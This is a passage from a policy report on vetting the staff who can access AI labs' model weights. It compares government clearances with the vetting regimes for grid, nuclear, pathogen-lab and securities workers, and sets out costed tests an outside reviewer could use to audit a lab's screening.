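The government can find things that a private employer can't. An intelligence agency might have a foreign talent programme's recruitment list, or know that the person who approached an engineer at a conference works for a foreign service. Government records would also help expose impostors. Anthropic disclosed in its stock-market filing, which Constantin quotes, that it has been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities". An agency that holds passport photographs and fingerprints could identify them more easily than a vendor that searches by name.

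Government adjudicators also have no stake in a lab's product launch, so they lack the incentive of a manager who badly needs a storage engineer to excuse an undeclared directorship. If several labs used the same adjudicators, a reviewer could compare the labs, and an engineer rejected by one for lying about a foreign employer could not simply try another.

Congress has shown some interest in the idea. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people with clearances, reported in 2025 that the Intelligence Authorization Act mandated an "AI Security Playbook" that would cover insider threats and clearance decisions. The site, which stands to benefit, concluded that demand for cleared AI specialists would surge. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal by Nevo, who co-wrote both RAND reports, makes personnel security one of five parts of a national programme. Nevo wants the country to have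 the option of reaching level 5, but doesn't argue that labs must do so now. Keeping that option open requires early preparation, because a lab can't create a pool of vetted engineers at short notice.

### The case against

At $5,500 each, investigating 200 people would cost $1.1 million, a trivial amount for a lab. The delay would be a much bigger problem. Suppose a lab hires 60 people a year who need access to model weights, and each waits eight months for a decision. On average, 40 people would be waiting at any time (60 × 8/12), while the lab's models may be out of date within a year. The government often grants interim clearances to shorten such waits, but these give people access before their investigations are finished.

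The larger loss would be the people who could never qualify. A lab that let only clearance holders access model weights would have to move 80 of the 200 staff in the example to other work, whatever their record. An agency could instead vet foreign staff without clearing them, but it would have fewer American records to search, and police in an authoritarian country would be no more helpful to it than to a vendor. So the government's advantage over vendors may be smallest for the candidates officials worry about most.

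Vetting on this scale would also expose many people to questions about their health, debts and families because a few are suspected of bad intentions. The answers would go into files like the 21.5 million that hackers stole from the government. The foreign-influence guideline treats close relatives abroad as a possible concern, so immigrants would face more questions than other candidates. The system may also be unfair to Americans whose families have been in the country for generations. RAND did an exploratory study of where bias might hold back Black applicants in the clearance process.

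The objection most specific to AI is that government vetting would give the state leverage over labs, since whoever decides who may work on a model has some power over the company that makes it. The government has recently been in open conflict with one of the labs it would be helping. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. A federal judge called the move "Orwellian". In June, when the Commerce Department cut off foreign users of Anthropic's newest models, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth boasted that his department had kicked the company out of its building "forever", Fortune (2026) reported. Tom's Hardware also reports that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre pushed out its new director,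 Collin Burns, after four days. White House officials had reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer.

The government has already used clearances in this way. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend the clearances of people at organisations linked to Chris Krebs, a former cybersecurity official who had contradicted Trump's claims about the 2020 election. The order named SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs worked. SentinelOne said it had fewer than ten cleared employees and expected little effect on its business. Such an order would have seriously affected a lab whose entire weights team depended on federal approval.

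Supporters can answer that NSPM-11 is voluntary, but vetting could still become an expectation of doing business with the Pentagon. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) interprets the partnerships as voluntary. But section 3(b) of the memorandum directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the administration's AI policies. Crowell & Moring, a law firm that advises government contractors, asks whether participation in another part of the memorandum, a reserve of private AI experts, will become an expectation of doing business with the Pentagon.

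A narrower arrangement would keep much of the benefit. An agency could check only the few people who can copy a model's full weights, with their consent, and advise the lab while leaving the decision to it. Candidates could get written criteria, reasons where secrecy permits, and an appeal to someone outside the agency, as contractors' employees already do when the government refuses them a clearance. These safeguards would make it harder to reject someone for political reasons, but a lab with large federal contracts might still hesitate to keep an engineer whom the Pentagon had advised it to remove.

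## How do regulators check vetting in private industries without clearances?

Power companies, nuclear plants, pathogen laboratories and stockbrokers in the United States have to vet staff who will never see classified information. In each industry the law requires certain checks, and a regulator can punish an employer that skips them. No similar rule applies to AI labs.

### The electricity grid

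Someone who can log in to a grid control centre could cut off the power to a large area. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit body, writes security standards for the companies that run the grid. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them, and section 215 of the Federal Power Act makes them binding. NERC's rules were voluntary until 2005, when Congress changed the law because investigators of the August 2003 blackout had found that companies broke several of them.

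NERC's staff standard, *CIP-004-7*, requires a utility to confirm a person's identity and search seven years of criminal records before giving them a login or unescorted entry to its more important systems. The search covers the person's current home and anywhere they lived for six months or more. If the utility can't search all seven years, it must search what it can and record why the rest is missing. A lab that kept similar records would be less likely to mistake a foreign researcher's unsearched years for years without a criminal record.

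The check is shallow because NERC does not require fingerprints, a credit report or questions about outside jobs, and each utility writes its own criteria for judging convictions. The rules on access are stricter. Every quarter the utility must verify that everyone with active access has an authorisation record, for example by comparing the list of people it approved with the list of accounts on the system. When someone leaves or is dismissed, the utility must remove their remote and unescorted access within 24 hours.

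NERC's six regional bodies audit the utilities, and FERC staff lead some audits themselves. According to FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025), its auditors request documents, interview staff, watch demonstrations and visit sites, and for some requirements they check a sample. Utilities must keep their evidence for three years. Most of the evidence NERC suggests is written procedures and dated lists, so an auditor can check a lot without reading anyone's criminal record.

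NERC grades a vetting failure by the number of people the utility didn't check. One unchecked person is a "lower" violation and four or more is "severe", whatever the size of the company. At a large company, a small random sample like those in SOC 2 audits would probably include none of the four.

The penalties are often light. White & Case's *NERC Case Notes* describe a utility that found seven people whose checks had expired and let them keep their access while it renewed the checks. The violation was severe on NERC's scale, but the regional body judged the risk minimal, partly because the utility knew all seven people, and imposed no penalty. Familiarity is a weak reason for that judgment, since Google also knew Linwei Ding. White & Case also reports a $7,000 penalty in a 2010 case for a utility that had checked one employee about a month late and fallen short on training. According to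 a 2010 NERC notice of penalty, another utility checked its staff when it hired them but missed 33 of the repeat checks due every seven years, a gap that an audit of new hires alone would not have found.

### Contractors and cloud companies on the grid

The standard also covers contractors' workers, and the utility must have a way to verify that their employers checked them properly. One utility relied on signed statements from its contractors. Auditors found that one contractor in their sample had no statement and that nobody at the utility had looked at the criteria or results behind the others. The case ended in 2019 with a $1 million penalty for 13 violations, but the regulators rated the one on contractors a minimal risk.

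Contractors can also be slow to report that someone has left. White & Case describe a supplier that was supposed to tell a utility within four hours when it dismissed a worker with a badge. The supplier reported one dismissal late, so the utility did not cancel the badge until about 36 hours afterwards. The supplier sent notice of another dismissal to the wrong email address while the utility's offices were closed for Thanksgiving. Nobody used either badge in the meantime.

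Vetting at cloud companies is harder to check. FERC's staff warn that a utility may be unable to confirm that a cloud company checked the identities and backgrounds of the cloud company's employees. In 2025 they found two utilities that used cloud services to control access to buildings or systems and could not show that they met the personnel standard. Some suppliers had advertised their cloud services as compliant when the services met only some of the rules. An AI lab that rents servers is in a similar position, except that no auditor has asked it for this evidence.

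In March 2026 FERC approved a replacement, NERC's *CIP-004-8*, which keeps the same checks and extends them to people with access to computing hardware shared by several systems. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives the starting date as April 2028, but the formula in FERC's order points to July.

### Nuclear power plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires much deeper vetting. NRC's *Access Authorization* explains that the agency tightened its rules after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The current rules, in section 73.56 of title 10 of the federal regulations (eCFR, *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*), cover people who enter the protected parts of a plant without an escort and people who could affect its safety or security by computer, even remotely.

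When a plant wants to hire a network administrator, she must consent in writing, and the plant verifies her identity and reviews her full credit history. It asks about her past three years of work, including every employer in the most recent year. If a former employer doesn't answer within three business days, the plant must record this and find another source. It also checks references from people who aren't her relatives.

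Under section 73.57, the plant sends her fingerprints through the NRC to the FBI, which returns any criminal record it holds. The plant can't refuse her solely because of an arrest more than a year old if the file shows no outcome. This protects her because official records often lack the court's decision.

She then takes a standard psychological test. A psychologist or psychiatrist must also interview her, because running the plant's networks is one of the jobs that the rule treats as critical. The plant's "reviewing official" weighs all the information and decides whether she is trustworthy and reliable. If the official decides she is not, the plant must tell her why and offer an impartial internal review, but she has no access during that review.

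Once she has access, she must promptly report any arrest, and she and her colleagues must report worrying behaviour in one another, a practice known in the rule as behavioural observation. Everyone is trained in it and passes an exam, then repeats either the training or the exam each year. Her supervisor reviews her annually, and the plant repeats her criminal and credit checks at least every three years, compared with every five for most staff. It repeats the psychological assessment within five years. If a check is overdue, the plant must suspend her access until the check is complete. The utility with seven expired checks left everyone's access in place.

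A contractor may do the screening, but only the plant can grant access. The plant must have its whole vetting programme audited about every two years by people independent of those who run it, and it must audit off-site screening contractors about every year. Its contracts must let it inspect contractors and their subcontractors without warning and take away copies of documents. Plants can share these audits. The people who collect and handle the personal data must also pass checks.

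NRC representatives can see vetting files without the employee's consent, but a private auditor normally can't. Plants also share their refusals, and someone refused at one plant can't enter another, even with an escort, until the second plant has completed its own full check.

The system still works only if there is something to find. Sharif Mobley, an American, worked as a labourer at several nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008 after passing the checks of the time. In 2010 Yemen detained him as a suspected member of al-Qaeda. Nobody has shown that he harmed a plant, or planned to, while he worked there, so we can't tell from the case whether the vetting failed or there was nothing yet to detect.

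### Laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens

The Federal Select Agent Program controls who may work with pathogens and toxins such as the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run it under a 2002 bioterrorism law. The laboratory nominates a person, who sends the FBI a form and fingerprints. The FBI searches its records and other government databases for a fixed set of grounds for denying access, and the programme tells the laboratory whether the person may have access. Approval lasts at most three years.

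Grounds for automatic exclusion include a conviction or pending charge for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, unlawful drug use, a dishonourable discharge, and commitment to a mental institution. Nationals of countries that the State Department lists as sponsors of terrorism are also excluded unless they are permanent residents. The programme may also refuse someone whom a federal agency reasonably suspects of terrorism or of being an agent of a foreign power, a ground that no screening vendor could check.

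The laboratory doesn't have to interpret a criminal record or even see one, and it can't overlook a ground for exclusion. A 30-year-old felony unrelated to biology excludes a scientist, but a dismissal last year for taking samples home does not. A Chinese citizen passes unless some other ground applies, because China is not on the State Department's list.

CDC and Agriculture Department inspectors visit the laboratories and can compare the list of approved people with the records of who entered and who handled the stocks. The rule applies to anyone with access, so a contractor's technician who could take a vial needs the same approval as a professor.

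The case of Bruce Ivins, an Army microbiologist, showed the limits of fixed grounds for disqualification. The FBI concluded that he had posted the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, but he died in 2008 before any trial, and some scientists dispute the finding. He was still working with dangerous pathogens years after the FBI checks began. A panel that studied his psychiatric records reported in 2011 that his history would have disqualified him from a clearance if officials had known about it. The programme's mental-health ground is too narrow to cover most such histories.

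Since then the government has required laboratories that hold the most dangerous agents to assess each person's suitability before and after granting access, and to give colleagues a way to report concerns. In 2009 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity had doubted that the evidence for such measures justified a national programme. Insider attacks are so rare that a regulator could run these checks for decades without learning whether they prevent any.

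### Securities firms

When a firm hires a stockbroker, it files Form U4 with the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises brokers under the oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The form lists the broker's past jobs, outside business, criminal charges, customer complaints and some financial problems. The firm must look into the broker's character and record and, within 30 days of filing, check the form against public records. Federal law also requires fingerprints from most staff, including back-office workers who handle money or securities.

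The firm chooses whom to hire, but the Securities Exchange Act disqualifies people with certain records, including any felony conviction in the past ten years, unless the regulators make an exception. Brokers who work as independent contractors register the same way employees do. When a broker leaves, the firm must file another form giving the reason. New York's highest court has protected firms from defamation suits over what they write on it, so they can be franker than an ordinary former employer.

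Much of this record is public. Anyone can look up a broker's employment history, customer disputes and disciplinary record on FINRA's BrokerCheck website. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) used this data and found that about 7 per cent of advisers had a misconduct record, and that these advisers were about five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half lost their jobs after misconduct, but many of those found another in the industry within a year. The study probably misses some misconduct, because customers don't always complain and brokers can ask arbitrators to remove complaints. It still measured how well past records predict later conduct and how employers responded to misconduct. Outsiders can't do that for the other three industries, because their files are confidential.

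The result doesn't carry over directly to the theft of model weights. Mis-selling is common and people repeat it, but a thief may have no earlier offence.

In 2017 FINRA fined J.P. Morgan Securities $1.25 million for failing over eight years to make timely or adequate background checks on about 8,600 staff who did not need to register as brokers. Four people with disqualifying convictions had worked there. The fine came to about $145 for each late or inadequate check.

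### The four systems compared

| | Grid | Nuclear plants | Pathogen laboratories | Securities firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who collects | The utility or its contractor | The plant or its contractor, with FBI records | The FBI | The firm, with FBI records |
| Who decides | The utility | The plant's reviewing official | The programme, from the FBI's findings | The firm, unless the law disqualifies the person |
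| Who audits | NERC's regional bodies and FERC | Independent auditors hired or employed by the plant, and the NRC | CDC and the Agriculture Department | FINRA and the SEC |
| What the auditor can see | Procedures, access lists and sampled evidence | The NRC can read full files | Approvals and access records | Forms and the firm's files; the public sees part |
| Contractors | Same checks, which the utility must verify | Same checks, with yearly audits of off-site screeners | Same FBI check | Contract brokers register like employees |
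| Legal authority | Federal Power Act | Atomic Energy Act | 2002 bioterrorism law | Securities Exchange Act |

### What an AI lab could adopt now

AI labs could adopt the power grid's quarterly comparison of access lists without a new law and without revealing private facts. A lab would compare the accounts that can read its model weights with its list of screened and approved people, and count the mismatches. Grading by the number of people missed would also suit weights better than grading by percentage, since one person is enough to copy them.

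A lab could also follow the nuclear rule and name an official who decides on access, repeat checks on its administrators every three years, and offer an internal review to anyone it refuses. It could insist on unannounced audits of suppliers and their subcontractors. Several labs that rent from the same cloud company could share one audit, as nuclear plants do, which would give the cloud company less reason to refuse.

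Behavioural observation may also be worth copying, since people around the thieves in the Defense Department study sometimes noticed worrying behaviour before the arrests. But a lab would need to define what staff should report, such as a colleague asking for files unrelated to their work. Otherwise they may report people for being foreign, unhappy or odd.

A lab could adopt the securities industry's requirement that staff declare outside jobs and directorships. Of the four systems, only this one keeps asking staff about them, although that question mattered most in Ding's case. A dishonest employee can leave the form blank, but a false declaration gives the employer a clear reason to act once it learns the truth.

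FERC's handling of exceptions would also be a useful model. NERC proposed standards that would let utilities decide for themselves that a system could not meet certain technical rules. FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) approved the standards but ordered NERC to set criteria for these exceptions, make utilities report each one, and send FERC anonymised totals every year. Anthropic has said that its security controls have exceptions, and a count of them would be a similar disclosure.

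California's frontier AI law could make some of these commitments enforceable, because the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million from a large developer that breaks its own published framework. A lab that put the quarterly comparison in its framework would risk a penalty for skipping it.

### What would need a statute

A private employer can use fingerprints to get a person's criminal record from the FBI only if a law authorises the check, as laws do for nuclear plants and securities firms. A similar law for AI labs would prevent most mix-ups between people with similar names. It could also copy the pathogen programme, with the government checking each person for signs that they work for a foreign power and returning only a yes or no, although an engineer refused on secret grounds would find it hard to contest the decision.

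A legal duty to screen could also let labs use the exceptions to California's limits on conviction questions and old records, which a stricter company policy can't do.

Without a statute, labs would face legal risk if they told each other whom they had turned down. A joint register of those people could count as a consumer reporting agency under the FCRA and have all the duties of a screening vendor. Rejected engineers might also accuse the labs of illegally agreeing not to hire them. The nuclear rule avoids much of this risk by requiring plants to share the information and giving the person a right to see and correct it.

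Only a law could give an inspector the right to open a lab's vetting files without the lab's consent. Congress could limit that right to files on the few hundred people with access to model weights. A public register like BrokerCheck would be a mistake for this group, because customers don't choose which engineer guards the weights, and the list of names would be very useful to spies.

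## How could an outside reviewer test vetting quality within these limits?

Most of the tests a reviewer could run on a lab's vetting are inexpensive, and several can be done without personal files. Getting the lab to agree to them is harder, because few outsiders have the power to insist.

### Who can demand evidence today

The European Commission has the strongest power now in force. Since August 2, 2026 it has been able to send binding requests for information to providers of general-purpose AI models. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Commission sent the first requests on August 29 and that some covered safety and security, including protection against "physical, human and AI-related risks". In October the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese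 companies, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026).

"Human" risks could well include dishonest employees, but the published accounts do not quote the questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* notes that the requests came a few weeks after a series of cybersecurity incidents at large AI labs, so the Commission may have cared more about runaway software than staff. A company that gives misleading answers risks a fine, and inadequate safeguards can cost up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If the answers fall short, the Commission can evaluate the model, but that would reveal nothing about the people who administer it. Written questions are therefore more useful for vetting.

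In the United States, the developers' promises are mostly voluntary. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees, the Associated Press reported. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, and an auditor appointed under it would examine vetting only if the company asked. Anthropic and OpenAI also promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, but OpenAI's list of what its evaluators may see does not include personnel files.

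The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in Congress in June, would require independent audits and incident reports, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the bill to add audit duties for AI systems that help build new models. Neither account mentions staff vetting, so an auditor under the act might review a lab's safety tests without checking who can copy its model weights.

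Customers can negotiate for evidence that the law doesn't entitle them to. A small firm that pays for a chatbot will get a SOC 2 report at best, but a customer with a contract worth hundreds of millions of dollars could require the lab to share the results of specified tests. The US Defense Department is such a customer, having announced contracts in 2025 worth up to $200 million each with four frontier AI companies (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). In October 2026 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, urged the department to ask AI developers about their counterintelligence measures, their most sensitive assets and their controls on employee access, according to IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models*. The department could include such questions in its next contract without waiting for Congress.

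### S. 5601, a bill for the Pentagon's AI suppliers

Banks also wants to make companies answer some of these questions. On September 29 he and Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. The defence secretary would have 180 days after enactment to issue rules requiring large AI suppliers to report their policies on personnel vetting, insider threats, access controls and the protection of model weights, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). Suppliers would submit this information with any bid and certify at least every 90 days that it was still accurate. Vincent adds that they would have to report who has access to the weights.

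The bill covers companies that have or are seeking Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total. They must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous three years, or use a model from a company that did. They would have 72 hours to report an acute national security risk, such as the theft of model weights, and seven days to report a material vulnerability.

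These deadlines grew out of a bill that Gillibrand introduced in June. The text from Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) lists foreign attempts to reach a model through "compromised personnel" or "covert affiliations" among the threats it addresses. If the rules under S. 5601 used the same words, a lab might have to report an engineer whose hidden second job served a foreign adversary.

Under S. 5601, the Pentagon would learn more about the depth of a supplier's vetting than about its coverage. A supplier could truthfully certify every 90 days that its vetting policy had not changed even if dozens of its contractors had never been checked. The list of people with access to the weights would be more useful, because an official could ask for each person's screening date. A supplier that knowingly certified something false might also face a fraud case like the one the Justice Department brought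 against USIS. But the reports would go to the Pentagon, not the public, and a lab with no Pentagon sales might not have to report at all. The Pentagon left Anthropic out of the agreements it announced with eight companies in May.

The bill went to the Senate Armed Services Committee and will lapse in early January 2027 if Congress does not pass it by then. It could still pass as part of the annual defence policy bill. In Fox's interview *Sen Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*, Banks described language in that bill that would require AI contractors to report potential insider threats. But in mid-November, The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the defence bill's future uncertain.

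A weaker House proposal, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Jackson, 2026), would have the defence secretary write guidance on vetting, monitoring and access for AI contractors, but would not require any contractor to follow it. The guidance would still have to identify which roles need closer security, and a reviewer could use that list to judge whether a lab had left out any of those roles.

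### Tests that use documents, dates and totals

A reviewer who has a lab's cooperation can choose among six tests. The estimates of her time are rough guesses.

The reviewer can begin by comparing the vetting policy with the vendor order form, on which the lab selects the searches it wants for each kind of job. The lab may promise a thorough check in its policy but order only a "national" database search. A recent invoice will show whether the lab still buys what the form lists. This comparison takes about two days and involves no personal data, but it can't show whether anyone skipped the check. It also misses searches the lab does itself, such as those of foreign company registers, so the reviewer has to ask for that procedure separately.

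Comparing the full access list with screening dates gives a reviewer the best value for money. The list covers every account that can read, copy or administer the weights. For each account's owner, the lab gives a number instead of a name, along with the dates when it granted access and finished the checks. The reviewer then counts the people with no check, a late check or an expired one.

The reviewer should watch an engineer export the access list from the system, because a list from the personnel department will omit anyone the department doesn't know about. Even the export can leave people out. One permission group may contain another with 30 more people in it. Five engineers may know the password to a service account, which is a login for a program. Some administrators can't read the weights today but could give themselves permission in a minute, so they belong on the list too.

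This may take five days. It won't cover a technician who can open a server but has no account, so the reviewer also needs the data centre's badge list.

A lab could fill part of that gap by reporting totals of findings and decisions. For example, it might report that over three years it screened 500 candidates for jobs with access to model weights, that 20 had a finding, and that it rejected five of those, limited the access of three and approved twelve. The totals have to include rejected candidates, because otherwise a lab that turns away the right people looks the same as one whose checks find nothing.

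If the lab reported a total of zero findings, the reviewer would suspect that the checks were shallow or that nobody had recorded the results. If 3 per cent of staff with access to model weights had something in their past that a proper check would turn up, the chance of finding nothing among 300 of them would be about 1 in 9,000. Collecting the totals takes about two days, but the reviewer can't tell from them whether the five refusals were sensible. The lab also does the counting, and it may leave out a finding that a manager dismissed over the telephone.

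### Tests of accuracy and judgment

The reviewer can measure accuracy by repeating the checks on employees who consent in writing. She orders a new report from a different vendor, looks up the original court files, and compares the results with the lab's report. At about $100 each, reports on 50 volunteers would cost $5,000, and the work would take her perhaps five days. But volunteers are a skewed sample, and if most of them have no record, the comparison will show little about how often either vendor misses one.

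An outside reviewer could test the lab's vendor on people who don't work at the lab. She could recruit 30 people whose court records she already has, get their written instructions for the searches, and order the same searches from the vendor that the lab does. If the vendor missed the records of six, her rough estimate of its miss rate would be 20 per cent. Lageson and Stewart made a similar comparison in New Jersey. The vendor might refuse, or take more care if it knew about the test. The 30 people's records might also come from counties that are easier to search than those where the lab's engineers have lived.

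A reviewer can test adjudication without seeing anyone's real file by writing 20 fictional cases, such as an engineer with a conviction for computer misuse, or one who declared a directorship abroad only after a colleague mentioned it. Each adjudicator decides independently whether to grant, limit or refuse access, and gives reasons. The reviewer then compares the decisions with the lab's written criteria and with one another.

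The share of files on which two adjudicators agree can overstate their consistency, because some agreement happens by chance. Suppose each approves 14 of the 20 files and refuses the rest, and they reach the same decision on 16, or 80 per cent. Two people who each approved 70 per cent of files at random would agree 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Cohen's kappa measures how far the pair is from chance towards perfect agreement, which here is (80 − 58)/(100 − 58), or 52 per cent.

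Some files should come in pairs that differ in one detail, with a week between them so that the adjudicators don't notice the similarity. If they approve a candidate whose parents live in Lisbon and refuse an otherwise identical one whose parents live in Shanghai, they are probably judging by origin.

Writing and scoring the files may take six days. The main weakness is that people are more careful when they know someone is testing them, and no impatient manager is waiting for a decision on a fictional file. The reviewer can restore some of that pressure by adding a note that the team needs the candidate by Monday. Adjudicators also receive facts in the test that a real check might never have found.

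A reviewer can learn what happens after hiring by interviewing the insider-risk team, which watches for threats from staff. She talks to team members separately and asks each to describe the last three closed cases without naming anyone, including what prompted each one, who investigated, and how many hours passed before the person lost access. She also asks who can overrule the team and who monitors its members. If the questions aren't specific, a reviewer can miss important facts, as the Pentagon did when it read Microsoft's security plan without learning that the unscreened workers were in China.

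Three days should be enough for the review. Staff may rehearse their answers, and the lab may choose whom the reviewer meets, so she should also speak to people who have left the team. With the lab's permission, she could ask an engineer to copy a large dummy file to a private account on an unannounced day, then measure how long the alert takes.

MeriTalk reports that Representative Josh Gottheimer, who wants mandatory government reviews of powerful models, said in November that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace those reviews. He was talking about testing models, and none of these six vetting tests requires a clearance. His point would be stronger for detecting hidden foreign ties, because sometimes only an intelligence agency knows who is paying an engineer.

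### A lab with 300 weight-access staff

Suppose a lab has 300 people with access to its weights: 180 employees in the United States, 40 employees in Europe and 80 American contractors from staffing agencies. The agencies screen the contractors and decide who passes.

| Test | Reviewer's time | 180 US employees | 80 contractors | 40 employees in Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy and order form | 2 days | All | Only if the agencies share their forms | All, though the list of checks is shorter |
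| Access list against dates | 5 days | All | All for access, but the agencies hold the dates | All, by date only |
| Totals of findings and decisions | 2 days | All | Only if the agencies keep count | All, with little on convictions |
| Repeat checks | 5 days, plus the reports | Volunteers | Volunteers | Volunteers, for jobs and degrees only |
| Invented files | 6 days | Everyone who decides on them | Nobody, unless the agencies take part | Everyone who decides on them |
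| Interviews | 3 days | Monitoring of their accounts | Monitoring of their accounts | Monitoring, within local privacy law |

The work takes 23 days, which comes to $46,000 at $2,000 a day. The repeat reports would bring the total to about $50,000, which is very little for a frontier lab.

The lab tells the reviewer that 290 people have access, but the export shows 300. The other ten are seven contractors whose project ended in the spring and three employees who changed teams. The lab removes their access that afternoon, but the reviewer keeps them in her results because any of them could have copied the weights that morning.

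Of the 180 US employees, 178 completed their checks before they got access and the other two completed them three weeks afterwards. All 40 European employees completed the checks that local law allows. The agencies give dates for 62 contractors, all of them before access, and will say only that the other 18 "passed". The reviewer therefore has dated proof that 280 of the 300 people, or 93 per cent, had some check before access. If the 18 were also on time, the true number would be 298.

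According to the order forms, one agency bought the same searches as the lab for 50 of the 62 contractors, but another bought only a national database search for the other 12. The reviewer can therefore show that 228 people, or 76 per cent, had the lab's full list of US checks before access. That figure excludes the 40 Europeans, although the lab did nothing wrong in their case.

For the repeat checks, she picks 60 people at random from the 260 in the United States, and 42 agree. One new report contains a conviction that the original missed. She can report this result for the 42 volunteers, but she can't turn it into an error rate for the lab. The lab's three adjudicators decide the invented files consistently, which is evidence about decisions on the 220 employees, but she has no evidence about how the agencies decide.

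She could certify how many people had access on the day of the export, how many of them had a dated check before getting access, and how many of those checks met the lab's own standard. She could also certify that the lab's adjudicators followed its written criteria in fictional cases, and describe how the team handled the alerts it told her about. She could not certify that all weight-access staff had been screened, that the reports were accurate, or that none of the 300 intends to steal the weights. Nor could she say anything about the cloud company's technicians, who have no accounts and so never appeared on the list.

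### Would publishing the results help spies?

A lab can reasonably object that detailed results would help the people it wants to keep out. If a foreign intelligence service read that one staffing agency buys only a national database search, it would have its recruit apply through that agency. Alert thresholds and the location of the office with the weakest checks would be just as useful to it.

The objection is weaker for the list of checks. The US government publishes its clearance guidelines and the vetting rules for grid and nuclear staff. A spy can also learn much of a Californian lab's list by applying for a job and reading the notice that candidates get. A coverage figure doesn't help a spy much either, because knowing that 20 of 300 people lack proof of a timely check does not reveal which 20.

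The usual compromise is a confidential report with a public summary. The lab's board would get the full report, and a regulator or a large customer could ask to see it. The summary would give the counts and list the tests the reviewer ran and those the lab refused. The reviewer could hold the summary back for 90 days so that the lab had time to check the 18 contractors, and then publish the figures from before and after those checks.

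The reviewer should write the public summary herself, because one can omit the screening results, as a SOC 3 report does. The lab could ask her to remove details that would help an attacker, but not to change a figure or a conclusion, and she would state how many details she had removed.

Readers would still have to trust her because the evidence would stay secret, even though the lab would usually be paying her. A second reviewer not chosen by the lab could read the confidential report and say publicly whether the summary was fair. That would take a day or two and would not require seeing any employee's file.
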